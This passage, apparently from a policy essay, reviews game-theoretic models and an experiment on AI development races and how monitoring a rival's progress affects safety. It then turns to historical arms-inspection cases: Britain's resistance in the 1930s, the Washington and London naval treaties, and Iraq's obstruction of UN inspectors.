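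In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, so a developer that sees a rival slow down cannot slow down in response. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

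The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh found that the outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. If the hazard is low, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. If it is high, firms can sustain pacing. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and a firm that expects its rival to race will also race.

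They then supposed that each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, when the rival releases them. A firm that breaks away can then build a lead before the other notices. A longer delay allows a larger lead and makes breaking away more tempting.

In one of the paper's examples, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the hazard is the same at every level of capability beyond what is safe, the firms cannot sustain pacing when it is below 0.5, however transparent they are, and can sustain it with any delay when it is 1 or more. The longest delay at which they can sustain pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and about 0.61 at 0.9. A unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability, so these numbers do not translate into months. The delay therefore matters most when the danger is moderate.

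Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Such reports would show a rival where the company stands. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that information makes the race less dangerous because it lets each firm respond before the other gets far ahead. But if both firms expect a race, they will still race, however short the delay.

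In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treated stopping as permanent and varied how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. They found that when firms learn this instantly, they halt by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. When firms learn it very slowly, one that stops alone gives up profit without making the world safer in time. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain.

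Faster monitoring can also do harm. Each firm would like to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, and quick detection makes waiting less risky. The harm depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational rather than the kind that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms very rarely do. When trust is intermediate, a moderate improvement in monitoring can tempt each firm to wait for the other, which destroys an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Further improvement restores that equilibrium. So an agreement that introduces somewhat better monitoring could, for a while, do worse than one with weaker monitoring.

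*Racing to Ruin* concerns evidence that a rival has stopped, which a firm could provide without showing how capable its models are. Evidence of pacing would also have to show capability.

A wide gap may not lead to a mutual pause either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe can be worse than defeat by the rival in this model, and if it is bad enough, both states pause. If the states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. But with a wider gap, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

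Their paper also finds that a pause is more feasible when the states are less sure what building superintelligence would require, because neither can be confident of winning a sprint. This uncertainty is about the technology rather than the rival, so monitoring would not necessarily remove it.

### When a safety warning reveals progress

So far, the competitors' information has been fixed from outside, but a developer can often decide what to reveal. A warning about danger may also be a sign of progress. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), Ding uses the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the vulnerabilities, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had built a model able to find them.

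In Ding's model, a lab finds verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. If it does, defenders take precautions that lower the chance of an accident. A competitor cannot see how advanced the lab is, but it knows advanced labs find such evidence more often. The competitor can keep to its schedule or speed up, and speeding up raises the chance of an accident. Advanced labs lose more than others if the competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

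The paper's numerical example shows how these incentives combine. When a lab finds evidence of danger, there is a 70 per cent chance that it is advanced. The competitor will speed up only if it thinks the chance is at least 60 per cent. If it always sped up after a warning, too many advanced labs would stay silent, and warnings would no longer be good enough evidence of progress. The result is a balance:

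| | Smaller reward for warning | Larger reward for warning |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn, among those with evidence | 18% | 33% |
| Other labs that warn, among those with evidence | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that the competitor speeds up after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

Larger rewards for publishing warnings lead labs to publish more of them, but beyond a certain point the harm from a faster race outweighs the benefit of the precautions. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model, because a lab whose only reason to warn is to avoid an accident will not do so if the competitor's response would make an accident more likely.

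Ding then adds a confidential channel, a form of selective disclosure, through which labs can warn defenders without telling competitors. With the smaller reward, the chance that a public warning prompts the competitor to speed up falls from 61 to about 8 per cent, and the reduction in accident risk grows to 0.159 percentage points, even though the confidential channel reaches fewer defenders.

Compulsory reports could intensify competition more than voluntary ones. If every lab had to publish its evidence of danger, advanced labs could no longer stay silent. In the example, the competitor would then conclude that a reporting lab had a 70 per cent chance of being advanced, and would always speed up.

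The numbers are invented, and Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that labs respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The result also depends on the follower having a real chance to catch up, because news of a lead too large to close would discourage the follower instead.

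### How people behave when they can see the gap

Models of this kind assume that competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

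The company that had gone furthest won a prize. The winner's unsafe choices increased its risk of a setback that would wipe out its earnings. Participants faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which applied in full to a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round. They could see their rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk throughout.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either. The results about competition come from analyses that the researchers had not planned.

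The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the rival had just chosen it. Position had a weaker effect. When both sides had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent, so being behind raised them. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis excluded participants' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113).

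The paper's title simplifies the estimated effect of falling behind. If a participant had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the coefficients imply that each step the participant was ahead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19 per cent. Such participants may have kept taking risks because it was working.

The experiment cannot show whether seeing the gap made people less careful, because everyone could see it. To find out, researchers would need to hide the rival's progress from some pairs and compare their choices with those of the other pairs. The setback also harmed only the participant who suffered it, whereas in the formal models a disaster harms everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han do offer some evidence for one concern about monitoring, that reports of a rival's carelessness may encourage more carelessness.

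### What an agreement changes

If an agreement revealed each party's position but set no limits, the parties could react however they liked. Adding limits would prevent some of the reactions that make the information dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can show the effect, although they did not use it this way. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4 because the follower could otherwise overtake by taking greater risks. If an enforceable rule set a minimum safety level of 0.5, the follower could go no lower, so the leader could choose 0.7 and still win. With a minimum of 0.8, the leader could take full precautions. The rule helps most when the parties find that they are level. Without it, both would cut their safety to zero, but with a minimum of 0.8, the chance of disaster is at most 20 per cent.

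A minimum like this resembles the safeguards that a pacing agreement would require. A compute threshold instead limits how far the parties can go and does not directly govern how careful they are. While both parties obey it, neither can win the race, and knowing who is ahead matters mainly for what would happen if the agreement broke down. A country that knew it would win a renewed race might be more willing to leave, while one that expected to lose might try to prepare in secret.

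The protection therefore lasts only as long as each side can detect violations and respond in time. The findings on delay apply more directly to a real agreement than the one-off models do, because they concern parties that keep watching each other and can withdraw their own restraint. The parties in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control can do the same.

Agreements can also change what the parties stand to lose. If the leader promised to share the benefits of its AI and the follower believed the promise, enmity would fall. In the example with a gap of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 1, even without a minimum standard. But governments that are far apart in strength may want different terms.

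Monitors would also find only a range, such as the two to eight months in the earlier example, rather than the exact gap that these models assume. A follower might sprint if it thought the gap was two months but negotiate if it thought the gap was eight. If decisiveness is high and the parties are close, a vague figure could be safer than a precise one. If the follower is taking risks to catch up because it wrongly believes that it is far behind, a more accurate figure could lead it to take fewer, provided that it trusts the source.

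## Britain's refusal of arms inspections and the naval treaties, 1921–1938

A state may want to hide its relative standing from friendly states as well as rivals. In the early 1930s Britain resisted permanent inspection of its armed forces partly because France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, would have learned how small Britain's military stockpiles were. Yet Britain was also keeping to naval treaties that showed, in tons, which countries were ahead at sea.

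### France's demand for inspection

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men with no air force or tanks, as a declared first step towards limits for all countries. In February 1932 about sixty states met in Geneva for the World Disarmament Conference to agree on those limits. Germany wanted equal treatment. EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference* recounts that France, the strongest military power on the continent, feared German rearmament and demanded security before it would reduce its own forces.

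French officials thought any limit on armies or air forces would need inspectors. Armies could expand quickly by calling up trained conscripts, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers could have avoided the need for inspectors by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, since outsiders would have noticed violations without entering a factory. Such a ban could have been very costly to the civilian economy.

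Inspection had a precedent in the 1920s, when Allied officers supervised Germany's disarmament. British and French officials believed that this had worked, but they may have overestimated its success, because from 1925 Germany was training pilots at a secret base in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go.

The dispute at Geneva was largely about what would trigger an inspection. Britain originally proposed that a disarmament commission should investigate on the spot if one government accused another of breaking the treaty. France wanted inquiries to run automatically, without any accusation, according to a London report in the Rotorua Morning Post's *Disarmament* (1933). The French plan would have brought inspectors to Britain regularly, whereas they might never have come under the British plan because nobody suspected Britain of cheating.

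The United States was more willing than Britain to be inspected. In a telegram signed by William Phillips, the under-secretary of state, and approved by President Roosevelt, it accepted inspection of government-owned weapons at any time, in use or in warehouses, and of privately owned stocks. It excluded only the processes of production. Britain, by contrast, was especially sensitive about revealing the quantities of its weapons.

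### Low stocks and the Locarno guarantee

From 1919 until March 1932, British governments told the armed services to assume in their planning that there would be no major war for ten years. Cutting reserves of shells and fuel was an easy way to save money, because a shortage of either is less visible than a missing battleship.

Much of Britain's naval position was public. *Powers' Arms*, a newspaper report of 1933, quoted the secretary of the Navy League as saying that Britain's navy had shrunk from 146,000 men in 1914 to 90,000, while Japan's had grown from 50,000 to 89,000. But foreigners could not easily find out how long the British fleet could keep fighting with the supplies it had.

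The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, explained its objection in a 1932 memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote. Some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which the Admiralty could accept only as long as other countries did not know. It added that stocks of particular materials might reveal parts of Britain's defence preparations. The second danger was an ordinary military vulnerability, but the first concerned how strong Britain looked to other countries. Secrecy partly made up for the low stocks, at much less expense than replenishing them. If inspectors had published the figures, Britain would have had to restock or accept the consequences, so a disarmament treaty might have obliged it to spend more on arms.

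In June 1933 a committee of ministers discussed who would act on the information. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The committee worried most about France. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain and Italy had promised to help France or Germany if the other attacked. The ministers heard that rigorous inspection would show France that the British obligation was "of no use at all".

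If France had doubted the guarantee, it would have had reason to keep a larger army, which would have strengthened Germany's case for rearming. Inspections meant to make disarmament safe could therefore have removed one of the assurances that made France willing to consider it. Coe and Vaynman count this as an instance of the transparency–security trade-off, but it does not quite fit their model, which assumes the danger comes from a rival, because the harm to Britain would have come from an ally losing confidence.

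The secrecy also harmed France, which was basing its plans on a promise that British ministers privately thought they might be unable to keep. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, in breach of Locarno, Britain did not respond with force, and its chiefs of staff advised that the services were in no condition for war with Germany.

British opposition to inspection outlasted the main negotiations. In February 1935, delegates at Geneva were discussing a narrower treaty on the manufacture and sale of arms. *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State* describes the shock when Lord Stanhope, the British delegate, rejected on-site inspection. William Strang of the Foreign Office told Wilson that he and Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, had urged the Cabinet to accept it and had lost. France had hoped to use the treaty to test whether inspection could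 work, and a French delegate complained that Britain wanted a "blank check" from France on German rearmament but would not join even an experiment in inspection. Wilson's telegram does not give the Cabinet's reasons, so it does not establish whether low stocks were still the cause.

### Whether the refusal wrecked the conference

Coe and Vaynman write that the attempts at general disarmament failed because Britain resisted cooperative monitoring. Press reports from September 1933 show resistance, but they also suggest that the British position was not yet settled. The Evening Post's *Inspection of Arms* (1933) relayed a claim by London's *Daily Herald* that the armed services strongly opposed inspection of arsenals and dockyards, and that the conference seemed doomed unless the Cabinet overruled them. A day later, the Rotorua Morning Post reported that the Cabinet badly wanted a signed agreement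 and refused to believe that supervision would prevent one. The two reports are compatible, since the services and the Cabinet may have disagreed.

Germany, where Hitler had been chancellor since January, settled the matter by leaving the conference on 14 October 1933 (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1933, General, Volume I*). A week later *Vanished Hopes*, another press report, said that the British Cabinet was giving up on any disarmament convention and that the armed services were preparing requests for more money. Even if Britain had accepted the French plan that summer, the inspectors would still have needed Germany to let them in, and Germany was already rearming in secret.

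France also saw little value in detecting violations without a response, so it proposed that the signatories commit to using whatever means and pressure were necessary to enforce the treaty. *Exclusion of America* reported that in June 1933 the American delegate, Norman Davis, accepted automatic and continuous supervision but not this duty. His colleagues explained that the United States would consult the other powers about a violation but would not guarantee any nation's honesty.

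Historians have often blamed the failure on French obstruction instead. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* disputes this, arguing that France made more concessions than any other great power there. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 had also damaged confidence that the League of Nations could protect anyone. With so many obstacles, the British objection was probably not decisive by itself. The documents more firmly support the narrower claim that Britain, with no known plan to cheat, opposed inspectors because of what else they would see.

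### Battleships that anyone could count

Delegates at Geneva were reluctant even to propose limits. According to Hansard (1933), the record of Parliament, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald said that every nation wanted to avoid "the production of figures", although one delegate after another privately begged him to produce some. His officials eventually produced figures.

The naval powers had begun with figures. On 12 November 1921, the first day of the Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, named the ships he wanted each of the three largest navies to scrap, including 30 of his own country's. The treaty that followed in February 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

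| Navy | Tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

No inspectors checked these limits. Capital ships were enormous, took years to build and were usually in full view of the port. Although the Admiralty was protective of its stores, it thought investigation of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". A French delegate at Washington remarked that a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing. A navy might hide a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected to notice a large one.

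Coe and Vaynman therefore treat the naval treaties as a deal that rested on unilateral monitoring. This is nearly right, but the Washington treaty also required each party to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship, and to give its displacement and main dimensions. These reports were a form of cooperation, though they revealed little that a naval attaché could not learn by other means. American officials were as wary of inspections as the British were, and feared that Japanese visitors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

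Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the conference transcripts, or in British and American internal papers, of the rival explanation that governments limited battleships because they were offensive weapons and left defensive ones alone. States argued about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to classify the ones it relied on as defensive. Cost is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because all three leading navies faced expensive building programmes that their governments wanted to escape, and that would have encouraged a naval agreement regardless of the monitoring.

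### How the Americans read Japan's instructions

The delegations at Washington knew roughly how many capital ships the others had, but they disagreed about how to measure relative strength. Hughes proposed fixing the ratios at existing strength, with unfinished ships counted according to how far construction had gone. This favoured the United States, which had 15 capital ships under construction. Japan disputed the method and asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its naval planners thought they needed at least 70 per cent to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific.

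Meanwhile a small American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and America, especially America. They should try for 65 per cent if they could not get 70, and could fall back to 60 if they had to, provided the powers agreed not to strengthen their Pacific bases. Hughes held to 60 per cent, and in December Japan accepted it in return for a freeze on fortifications across much of the western Pacific and permission to keep the new battleship *Mutsu*.

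The telegram revealed the least that Japan's government would accept, but no secrets about its ships. From that minimum, Hughes could infer how the government rated its chances in an unrestricted building race. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, did believe that Japan could not afford to compete with American industry. An agreement's monitoring rules could not have protected this information, because the Americans obtained it before there was an agreement.

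It is less clear how much the code-breaking changed the result. Hughes had opened with 60 per cent and might have insisted on it anyway. Yardley, who made the story public in a 1931 book, also had good reason to dramatize it. The book sold well in Japan, where many naval officers already resented the ratio. It let them argue that the Americans had cheated Japan as well as ranking it third.

### Advance notice, and a refusal to give it

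The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In the talks that followed, Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second conference in London. Outsiders could still count capital ships as easily as before, but Japan left because it no longer accepted a lower limit than the other two powers.

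Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936 that set no ratios. It limited the size of individual ships, with a maximum of 35,000 tons for a battleship, and relied on a data exchange. In the first four months of each year, every party had to tell the others which ships it planned to build. At least four months before laying a keel, a party also had to give the ship's displacement, dimensions, speed and guns. The parties would no longer agree on who should be ahead, but each would learn of a change early enough to respond and would not have to build ships in response to rumours.

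Nobody checked the declarations, which was the system's weak point. In 1937 Germany accepted similar obligations in an agreement with Britain. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship actually displaced nearly 42,000, and the Admiralty failed to recognise the excess of about a fifth.

Japan was outside the treaty and declared nothing. On 5 February 1938 the American, British and French governments sent notes to Tokyo about persistent reports that it was building battleships above the limit. The three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not or, failing that, for the ships' tonnage and gun sizes. In its note, the United States warned that without an assurance it would have to assume the reports were true.

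Japan refused a week later. It replied that exchanging information would do nothing for disarmament unless the powers also agreed to limit their total fleets, and that no one could logically conclude from its silence that it was building oversized ships. The second point had some merit, since a state may keep quiet on principle or, like Britain in 1932, to hide a weakness. But a government building only ordinary battleships could easily have calmed its rivals by saying so, and Japan knew that if it did not, they would assume it was building oversized ones.

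The three governments took Japan's silence to mean that it was building ships over the 35,000-ton limit. At the end of March they invoked a clause that released them from the limit, and in June they raised it to 45,000 tons. The United States then built the *Iowa* class at the new maximum. Japan's silence explains only part of the American build-up. Roosevelt had asked Congress for a 20 per cent larger navy in January, before the notes went out, when Japan was already at war in China.

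The suspicion was correct, but the new limit was still far too low. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Workers built it and its sister ship *Musashi* behind fences and screens, and American intelligence believed for most of the war that the class had 16-inch guns. Japan hid these exceptional ships to keep others from matching them, whereas Britain had hidden empty stores to keep others from lowering their estimates of its strength. Japanese planners believed that American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal and that a rival that learned the truth late would need years to catch up. By refusing to answer, Japan gave up any chance of holding its rivals to 35,000 tons, but it kept them from learning how much larger their ships would have to be.

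## Iraq's resistance to full inspection, 1991–2003

Unlike Japan, which hid battleships it was building, Iraq spent much of the 1990s obstructing inspectors who could have confirmed that its banned weapons were gone. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still armed, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

### From disarmament to invasion

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687, which barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, UNSCOM, would verify that the chemical, biological and missile programmes had ended, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would do the same for the nuclear one. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq complied. According to an article from the Arms Control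 Association, the burden of proof lay with Iraq. It had to declare everything, and the inspectors had to check its declarations.

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, expected inspectors to visit a few times and quickly certify Iraq's compliance, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the rest in 1991, along with records that could have proved the destruction. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a history that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, describes how this left Iraq unable to show that it had complied.

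Inspectors kept finding evidence that contradicted Iraq's declarations. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from leaving a site with documents about nuclear weapons work. Iraqi officials admitted to hidden projects mostly when inspectors confronted them with proof, a pattern that American officials called "cheat and retreat".

In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and described a biological weapons effort larger than the inspectors had suspected. The Iraqi government guessed what he would reveal, moved boxes of documents to his chicken farm, and hinted that inspectors should look there. The disclosures convinced Western analysts that Iraq was an expert deceiver, though the CIA later concluded that major concealment ended that year.

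UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and none returned for almost four years.

In November 2002, with American forces gathering nearby, Saddam let in inspectors from UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Its head, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for the inspectors. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The invasion began in March 2003. Time magazine puts the war's death toll at 4,486 American troops, 318 allied troops and untold thousands of Iraqis.

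Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led investigation, searched for the weapons and found no stockpiles. Its report *Regime Strategic Intent* concluded that Iraq had lost essentially all of its capability in 1991, and that Saddam's main aim since then had been to end the sanctions while keeping his regime secure. He wanted to rebuild the weapons once the sanctions ended, but had no written plan.

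### How doubt can deter

One explanation of Saddam's conduct is that he wanted his enemies to believe he might still be armed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models why a weak state might choose such a policy. In the model, a small power can pay for a weapons programme that may fail, and then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack.

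The small power does not know what kind of leader it faces. A dove never attacks and a hawk always does. An opportunist attacks a state that it knows to be unarmed, but attacks one that it knows to be armed only if it has particular reason to fear that state's leader.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the big power's leader is a dove with probability 50 per cent, an opportunist with probability 40 per cent and a hawk with probability 10 per cent. The small power loses 1 from an attack if it is unarmed and 0.1 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 0.18 and works half the time.

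If inspectors reveal everything, successful arming deters all the opportunists and reduces the damage from a hawk's attack. The programme is then worth ½ × (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.245 to the small power, which is more than it costs, so the small power always tries to arm.

If the small power admits no inspectors, the big power cannot tell whether the programme worked, so the weapons deter nobody directly and help only if an attack comes. When the chance of attack is *p*, the programme is worth ½ × 0.9 × *p*, which exceeds its cost only if *p* is above 40 per cent. In equilibrium the chance of attack is exactly 40 per cent, and the small power arms just often enough to deter the more cautious opportunists.

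| | Everything revealed | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack on an unarmed state | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of attack on an armed state | 10% | 40% |
| Small power's expected loss, including any spending on weapons | 0.435 | 0.40 |

Hiding its strength protects the small power from attack when it is weak, though it also makes an attack more likely when it is strong. In this example the protection slightly outweighs the added risk. The big power may gain too, because it faces an armed opponent less often. It would like to promise never to attack an unarmed state, but an opportunistic big power would break that promise once inspectors reported that the state was unarmed. Forgoing inspections makes the promise easier to keep.

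In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power's refusal to admit inspectors does not reveal whether it has weapons. The model assumes a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", for instance someone who might share weapons with terrorists. A state that displayed weapons would risk being thought to have such a leader and being attacked, so armed states keep quiet too. If the big power has little fear of a crazy leader, armed states show their weapons to deter an attack, and everyone can conclude that a state showing none has none.

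Ambiguity does little to restrain arming when weapons are cheap or the big power is very likely to be a hawk, because the small power will then arm anyway. If weapons are expensive enough, the small power would not build them even under full inspection, so the big power gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity. Ambiguity can also lead an opportunist to attack an armed state that it would have left alone had it known about the weapons.

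Another danger is a leader who would attack an armed state but leave an unarmed one alone. Baliga and Sjöström mention this type, the "tough dove", only in passing, but it matters for Iraq. Doubt about a state's weapons that deters an opportunist may provoke a tough dove, who would not attack if shown proof that the state was unarmed. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state that faces one enemy of each kind. Whether that state should stay ambiguous depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

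### The evidence for a bluff

Iran was an enemy that might attack a weak Iraq. The two countries had fought from 1980 to 1988, and *Regime Strategic Intent* reports that Saddam credited chemical weapons with stopping Iranian offensives. His forces also dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on rebels in March 1991, when all but two of Iraq's provinces were in revolt. He therefore had reason to think foreign and domestic enemies feared these weapons.

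Testimony also indicates that Saddam chose to leave doubt about Iraq's weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite a post-war study by Kevin Woods and colleagues, which reports that he told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought this would embolden his enemies. In June 2004, after his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out (National Security Archive, 2012).

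All of this testimony dates from after the invasion, when prisoners faced prosecution and had reasons to shape their stories. Saddam may have preferred to be remembered as a strategist who had fooled Iran. The Survey Group also found that no Iraqi decision-maker had described Iran as an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003, although all regarded it as the main enemy in the region. Iraq also kept denying that it had the weapons, which counts against a deliberate bluff, though people who disbelieve a denial can still be left in doubt.

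The recordings made at the time give the theory less support. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence in them that Saddam was trying to deter Iran. In 1998, shortly before the break with the inspectors, he told colleagues that they might suspect him of hiding weapons, but "We have nothing; not even one screw." He complained that Iraq had met most of the demands and still faced sanctions.

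### Palaces and bodyguards

Coe and Vaynman instead adopt the political scientist Gregory Koblentz's explanation that Saddam was protecting himself. During the 1990s the United States covertly helped his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

Inspectors most needed to see the places where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, so a complete search had to include them, but inspectors who toured them would learn how he was guarded. Inspectors also wanted to question the staff and search the premises of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam.

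Koblentz's best evidence is the pattern of obstruction. Almost all the visits that Iraqi officials blocked or delayed were to sites of this kind, which also caused the most bitter disputes in negotiations. In the captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. A leader who simply wanted to spread doubt about his arsenal could also have obstructed visits to factories and army depots.

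Observers could see part of this motive during the inspections. A Washington Institute analysis noted that Saddam wanted to stop UNSCOM from learning how his security organisations functioned, but it also assumed that he was protecting weapons he still had.

Fear of a coup explains Iraq's resistance in the late 1990s better than in the early years. The documents in the 1991 stand-off were about nuclear weapons, and Iraqi officials were then hiding real evidence of past programmes. *Sanctions with Inspectors* gives another explanation that fits the whole decade fairly well. Saddam and his advisers feared that every new admission would bring more punishment, and they came to doubt that any amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam described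 his choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The book acknowledges that this explanation does not account for Saddam's decision to readmit inspectors in 2002.

Saddam could have had all of these motives at once. He had reason to refuse particular searches because he feared for his safety, and without any reward he had little reason to accept the risk. If the doubt also worried Iran, he may have seen that as an unplanned benefit.

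Saddam may also have underestimated how uncertain American officials were about his weapons programmes. The Foreign Service Journal suggests that he thought the United States must know their true state. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* says he believed the CIA was far better at spying than it was. If he thought the Americans already knew the truth, their demands for proof would have looked to him like a pretext.

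### What the refusals proved

Obstructing inspectors is strong evidence of guilt only if an innocent state would rarely do it. Suppose analysts think a state is equally likely to be hiding weapons or not, and that a guilty state would obstruct inspectors 90 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would obstruct them 30 per cent of the time, obstruction raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 75 per cent. But if an innocent leader who feared assassination would obstruct them 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 53 per cent. Some American intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting its regime, but senior officials paid little attention.

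American intelligence agencies' assumptions made it hard for any evidence to clear Iraq. The agencies judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman note that these judgements rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was skilled at concealment, the agencies expected to find little direct evidence, so finding little did not reassure them. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that the agencies may also have assumed production would keep growing despite the inspections.

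In a 2006 review, the CIA faulted its analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism". A passage quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) acknowledges that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995. Still, Iraq had lied for four years and destroyed records that might have vindicated it, which gave the analysts good reason for suspicion, and better reason than its refusal to open a palace.

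It is less certain that proof would have prevented the war. Coe and Vaynman argue that if full inspection had posed no danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted it and the United States would not have invaded. Their argument assumes that the United States was a tough dove, which would leave an unarmed Iraq alone.

Much of what American leaders said and did suggests that the United States was a hawk. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy. In April 2002 George W. Bush told an interviewer he had decided that Saddam had to go. In March 2003 Bush publicly gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, but said privately that American forces would go in even if he left. By then inspectors had the right to enter Saddam's palaces and had done so.

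Proof of disarmament might still have mattered to other governments. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) pointed out that no other Security Council member had regime change as its official policy. France and Russia had favoured easing sanctions in return for partial compliance in the 1990s, and clear evidence of disarmament would have strengthened their case against the war.

Few states that negotiate over arms face a far stronger adversary that is also trying to remove their leader. A thorough inspection could have led to Saddam's death, whereas British ministers in 1933 had feared losing an ally's confidence. Two rivals of similar strength, neither trying to overthrow the other, would have less reason to fear inspectors. Saddam's secrets also had little to do with who was ahead, since everyone knew that Iraq was much weaker than the United States with or without chemical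 weapons. His bodyguards' routines had no bearing on whether he had disarmed, but inspectors could not search his palaces for weapons without observing those routines.

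## Soviet and American forces, from the missile gap to New START

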